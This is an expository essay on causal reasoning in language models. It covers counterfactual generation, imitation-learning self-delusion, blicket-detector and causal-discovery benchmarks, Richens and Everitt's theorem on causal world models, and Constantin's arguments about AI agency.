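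Editing a network also doesn't show what a particular piece of text would have been if the network had been different. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out that this is a rung-three question. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a second run may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the edit. The paper's method therefore infers random choices that could have produced the original text and keeps them fixed when it runs the edited model. The researchers found that common edits had unwanted side effects. For instance, edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated text.

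Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that counterfactuals about a language model's replies are much simpler when the change is to the prompt. Suppose we ask a model for its favourite colour and it replies "Blue". What might it have said if we had asked for its favourite food? According to Beckers, we can just ask it now, in a fresh conversation. If x is the new prompt, y is a possible reply to it, and x′ and y′ are the actual prompt and reply, then:

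P(yₓ | x′, y′) = P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

The answer is the same on all three rungs, which Beckers calls a particularly strong case of collapse. The second and third expressions are equal because the prompt comes from outside the model and only chance otherwise affects the reply, so there is no confounder. The first equals the others because knowing the original reply doesn't help predict how chance would affect the reply to a different prompt.

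That last step assumes that the model's choices are truly random. In practice, a computer uses a formula to generate numbers that only look random. Two models could produce each reply as often as each other but turn these numbers into replies differently, and so have different counterfactual answers, like the useless drug and the save-or-kill drug. Beckers prefers to treat the choices as truly random because developers intend them to be, and he considers how the numbers are generated irrelevant.

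Beckers's result concerns what a model would write, not whether the answer would be correct. Suppose a health official asks a model how many patients would survive if everyone took a drug. Although the three rungs coincide for questions about the model's reply, they remain distinct for questions about the drug's effect on patients.

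## Finding causes from data and by experiment

Recalling a causal fact and deducing an answer from a stated causal graph both depend on someone else having found the causes first. A sailor who wanted to find out alone whether barometer needles bring storms could toss a coin every morning and push the needle down when it lands heads. A low needle is normally a sign of low pressure, but the coin has nothing to do with the pressure, so low pressure will be about as common on heads days as on tails days. If storms are equally common too, pushing the needle doesn't cause them. For actions chosen this way, the answers on rungs one and two are the same:

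P(storm | push) = P(storm | do(push))

An agent can therefore get rung-two data by recording what it did and what followed, as long as no confounder influences its choices. Suppose the sailor has a bad knee that aches when the pressure drops, and pushes the needle whenever it aches. Storms will then follow most of the pushes, and the record will be as misleading as the hospital's.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

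A child who pushes a barometer's needle to STORM and then fetches an umbrella is treating their own action as evidence about the weather. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and show how a system trained to imitate an expert can make it.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In records of the expert's choices, the prize always follows, so P(prize | box 1) = 1. Now a system that doesn't know where the prize is imitates the expert by picking a box at random. If it treats its own pick like one of the expert's, it will be certain of winning whichever box it picks. The correct calculation, where θ is the box with the prize, is:

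P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, box 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The prize's location is a confounder, because it affects both which box the expert opens and what is inside that box. The system should treat the expert's choices as evidence about the location, but when it chooses a box itself, it should treat the choice as an intervention and learn only from what it finds inside. To do this, it needs to know the causal order. If someone placed the prize after seeing which box the system had picked, the pick could determine the location. The problem disappears if the system can see where the prize is.

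Language models face a similar risk. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu, but a model may write the same sentence as a guess. The model then predicts the next words from text that includes its guess, and may continue as if someone had checked. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a system to treat its own actions differently, using corrections based on what the expert would have done, but a fixed archive of text can't supply those corrections on demand.

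### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a system can in principle learn to experiment from records of others' experiments alone, if it can act when tested. An expert can follow a fixed routine, such as changing each variable in turn, and a system can learn to copy that routine on new causal structures. The results then contain all the information it needs to choose actions that achieve a goal, so it can learn to choose them by imitation too.

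The test used five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every round. The expert changed each variable once. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the earlier results to choose the best action. The expert had no secret knowledge of the graph, which avoids the problem with the boxes. A network learned to predict the expert's actions from records of these rounds. In those records, D never affected E, even indirectly.

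In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, but the network still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than simpler strategies did, such as repeating whatever had produced the largest E or relying on correlations. Follow-up experiments confirmed that the network had to intervene on the variables during the test, because observing them wasn't enough. In a version with ten variables, where only five mattered and those five were marked, the network learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations that were not in its training records.

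The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, on a game described in text. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture. To win, the player had to pick the object that was unique in one of these features, but was not told which feature mattered. Before the final choice, the player could change an object's features and see whether picking it earned a reward. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could discover that the third one mattered in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

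This was a small test. Chinchilla chose from a list of options, and the researchers had selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features. The result shows that a model trained on text can learn to experiment, but not that the models of 2023 could plan research. It also complicates Pearl's view that language models copy the causal models of the people who wrote their training text, because a model can also copy a method for finding causes and use it on a system that nobody has written about. Lampinen and colleagues add that an experiment's results still count as experimental data for someone who only reads about them.

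### Which objects switch on the machine?

Psychologists use a *blicket detector* to study how children find causes. This machine switches on when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and whether one is enough (an OR rule) or they must all be present (an AND rule). Knowledge of real causes helps little, because an object's appearance doesn't show whether it is a blicket.

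Suppose there are four objects, and numbers 2 and 4 are blickets. Under an OR rule, testing each object alone gives the answer in four tests. Under an AND rule, the machine stays off in all four tests. The player can then leave out one object at a time and put the other three on the machine. The machine will stay off only when the missing object is a blicket. Eight tests are therefore always enough to find two blickets among four objects.

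*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes a virtual version of the machine. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the early language models GPT-3 and Google's PaLM couldn't work out the causal structure in such tasks from observations alone. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* that later models reliably identified OR rules but often missed AND rules, even when the evidence for them was equally strong. Adults have a similar bias but children don't, and the researchers suggest that models may have picked up this bias from their training text. It shrank when a program had the model propose hypotheses and then eliminated those that the evidence contradicted.

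In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let people and models choose their own tests of four objects, two of which mattered. The table shows the percentage of the time they identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
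| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4 | 46 |

The researchers conclude that models still lag behind the top human players on AND rules. But they defined the top players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, although its 24 games for each rule used only six different arrangements. Neither was especially efficient, with adults averaging 11.2 tests in successful games with an AND rule and GPT-5 averaging 10.4.

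Another group of adults watched somebody else's tests instead of choosing their own. With AND rules, they identified the right objects 45 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who chose. Both groups saw the results of the same interventions, so the difference can't come from only one group having rung-two data. People who choose their own tests can check the explanation they have in mind.

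They can also choose tests badly. A player who thinks that object 2 works alone might keep testing it together with object 4, see the machine switch on every time, and never discover that it needs both. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a version of the task that measures this kind of confirmation bias in language models. The model alternates between guesses and tests for 45 turns, and the researchers compare the number of tests that fit its current guess with the number that go against it.

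### Statistical traps in data

Researchers often cannot experiment and have only a table of data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a benchmark with 75 datasets built around 15 common traps. In one, Simpson's paradox, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The paradox arises here because age affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

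The way people are selected for a dataset can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people have disease A, 100 have disease B, and 10 have both, so people with one disease are no more or less likely to have the other. A hospital admits everyone who has at least one of the diseases and nobody else, for a total of 190 patients. Among the 100 patients with A, 10 percent have B. Among the 90 without A, everyone has B. Someone who studied only these patients might conclude that A protects people from B. This is Berkson's paradox, a form of selection bias.

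Other questions are about mediation, meaning how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar in their lungs may have the same risk. An analyst who adjusted for tar would then wrongly conclude that smoking is harmless.

Ten models either answered directly from the raw data or wrote code to analyse it first. The table shows the scores of the two models that did best with code, as a percentage of available marks.

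| Type of question | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code | GPT-4.1, direct | GPT-4.1, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding and selection | 41 | 62 | 17 | 47 |
| Interventions | 45 | 52 | 34 | 43 |
| Counterfactuals | 19 | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Mediation | 58 | 50 | 53 | 49 |
| Finding causal structure | 37 | 27 | 16 | 24 |
| Applying results elsewhere | 44 | 51 | 24 | 49 |
| Average | 41 | 43 | 25 | 37 |

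Code helped most with confounding and selection, probably because comparing groups in hundreds of rows is hard without a computer. It helped less on questions where the main difficulty is deciding what to calculate, and it made both models slightly worse at mediation. Mistral 7B, a small model whose code often failed, fell from 14 to 8 percent on average.

The easiest questions named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while the hardest just asked whether the treatment affected the outcome. Without code, o4-mini's score fell from 61 percent on the easiest questions to 18 percent on the hardest. The marking may account for some of that drop. The easiest questions about Simpson's paradox asked whether the paradox was present, and models got marks for explaining it, so a short correct answer to a harder question could lose marks.

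A model may reasonably use variables' names to judge which variable affects which, but names can also mislead. Du and colleagues made one dataset in which a drink improved health and another in which it harmed health, and used each dataset with the drink called "HealthPlus" and with it called "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name in all four cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, so each model was right in two of the four cases.

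The models also misread real data on research grants in the Netherlands. They attributed differences in success rates to gender bias or Simpson's paradox, though a careful analysis supported neither. The journal article that the data came from, "Gender contributes to personal research funding success in the Netherlands", had made a similar mistake.

### Language models as experimenters

Several 2026 benchmarks combine these tasks by letting a model collect data, run experiments and then identify what causes what. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates crystals whose properties depend on one another through a hidden SCM. The model gets records of earlier measurements and can adjust one crystal. It must then predict a second crystal's resonance frequency and give the causal graph.

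With six variables and only the records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 percent of the time, but its F1 score for the arrows in the causal graph was 0.47. When it could also experiment, its accuracy fell to 80 percent and its F1 score rose to 0.80. A model can predict the frequency well with the wrong causal graph because this is a rung-one task. The second crystal's other properties were visible, so a formula fitted to the records could predict its frequency without representing how those properties affect one another.

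Many failures came from stopping too soon. In failed attempts, the model left about half of its permitted experiments unused and ended with hypotheses that contradicted its own data. Adding a step to check the hypothesis against the data raised accuracy from 48 to 60 percent on systems with four variables.

Conventional programs can still do better than language models at finding causes. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), the Peter–Clark algorithm, combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions, got an F1 score of 42.7 percent for the arrows, compared with 31.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9 for GPT-5.4 and 23.6 for random graphs. The language models tended to include too many arrows, while the algorithm left out those it couldn't establish. The researchers describe these results as a check on the benchmark, because its graphs have so many arrows that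 even random guessing scores fairly well.

The largest of these studies, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), examined where the process goes wrong. It ran 13 models through 6,727 simulated investigations with meaningless variable names. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome on a limited budget, and experiments used more of the budget than observations. Changing one variable at a time isn't enough to identify direct causes. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, an experiment on smoking alone would change the cancer rate and make smoking look like a direct cause. The experimenter has to hold tar fixed while changing smoking.

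When the researchers gave one mid-range model data from properly controlled experiments, it found the correct structure in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from experiments that didn't hold the other variables fixed, it found the correct structure in nine. When models worked alone on systems with linear effects, 94 percent of the errors the researchers could trace arose before the model had made any comparison that could isolate a direct effect. A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17 to 78 percent, but even then models ran a controlled experiment in only 15 percent of investigations. They mostly used the money to test more variables.

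Controlled experiments weren't necessary in those systems. Because the systems had no hidden variables and the outcome came last in the causal order, a standard regression on enough observations would have found the outcome's direct causes. But most models didn't run a regression either. In 80 percent of the linear investigations with stored observations, the model had enough data for one but never ran it.

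Simple statistical tools improved the results of several model families. A written five-step procedure got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never tried unprompted, but they still did worse than stronger models. The problem was mostly poor method, which tools and instructions can partly fix. The limit described by the Causal Hierarchy Theorem doesn't explain it, because these models could get all the interventional data they needed.

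### What an adaptable agent must know

An agent's decisions can also reveal what it knows about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

We can work out a rung-two probability by watching an agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one is 1 unit of bother, and getting caught in a storm without one is 4, so the agent should take it if the chance of a storm is above 1/4. We tell the agent that with probability q a machine will prevent any storm, and that otherwise someone will lower the air pressure. The chance of a storm is then (1 − q)s, where s is P(storm | do(low pressure)). We try different values of q and find that the agent stops taking the umbrella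 once q passes 0.6875. At that point (1 − 0.6875)s = 0.25, so s is 0.8.

The general proof uses such switching points to recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect how well the agent does. It works for almost all decision problems, with exceptions of measure zero, under these conditions:

- The agent makes the best decision after every *local intervention*, which changes a variable without taking the others into account, and after every random mixture of such interventions.
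- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The decision doesn't change the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, we can still recover an approximate model, though it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after such changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

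We can conclude little from the theorem about any existing language model, because nobody has shown that one adapts this well. The theorem requires an agent to make good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't see. Vafa and colleagues' route-planning networks, which failed after a few detours, fell far short of that standard. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but not a full causal model.

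Here, "learned a causal model" means that we could calculate the model from the agent's decisions, not that a probe would find a causal graph inside the network. The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent could learn such a model. If the training data don't determine the causal structure, the agent can't learn it from them, and so can't adapt reliably.

The third condition excludes experiments, in which an agent acts to change something and see what happens. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. It also proves that an agent that cares only about immediate results can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

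### Does acting in the world require causal models?

In her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, Constantin argued that a system can't pursue goals without causal and counterfactual reasoning about what its actions would lead to. She doubted that machine learning was on course to produce such reasoning.

Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the first part of this argument, but only for agents that can handle a wide range of changes. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without any model of why heaters work. The second part is weaker, because programs that play video games can easily get plenty of practice at acting and seeing the results, and Lampinen and colleagues found that even a system trained only on records could learn to experiment.

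Constantin withdrew much of the argument in *Rethinking AI*. She now expects the industry to eventually build minds as intelligent as ours. Her reasons are mostly about money and talent. For example, she hadn't expected investors to put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI-trained robots. She doesn't say agents can do without causal models, and she still thought the AI models of the time lacked agency.

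She also still believes that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She thinks papers and manuals leave out too much for an AI system to invent things that work the first time. She doesn't expect a model trained only on digital data to invent molecular nanotechnology, and she bets that no drug will enter clinical trials without laboratory tests on cells or molecules before animal tests.

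This is plausible, because reading more can't always replace an experiment that nobody has done. The bet about drugs is a poor test of the idea, though, because companies would probably run cheap laboratory tests even if they trusted the AI system completely. Her claim also applies only to systems that can't act. A language model that controls a robot or orders laboratory tests interacts with the physical world, and what it learns will depend on how well it chooses its experiments.
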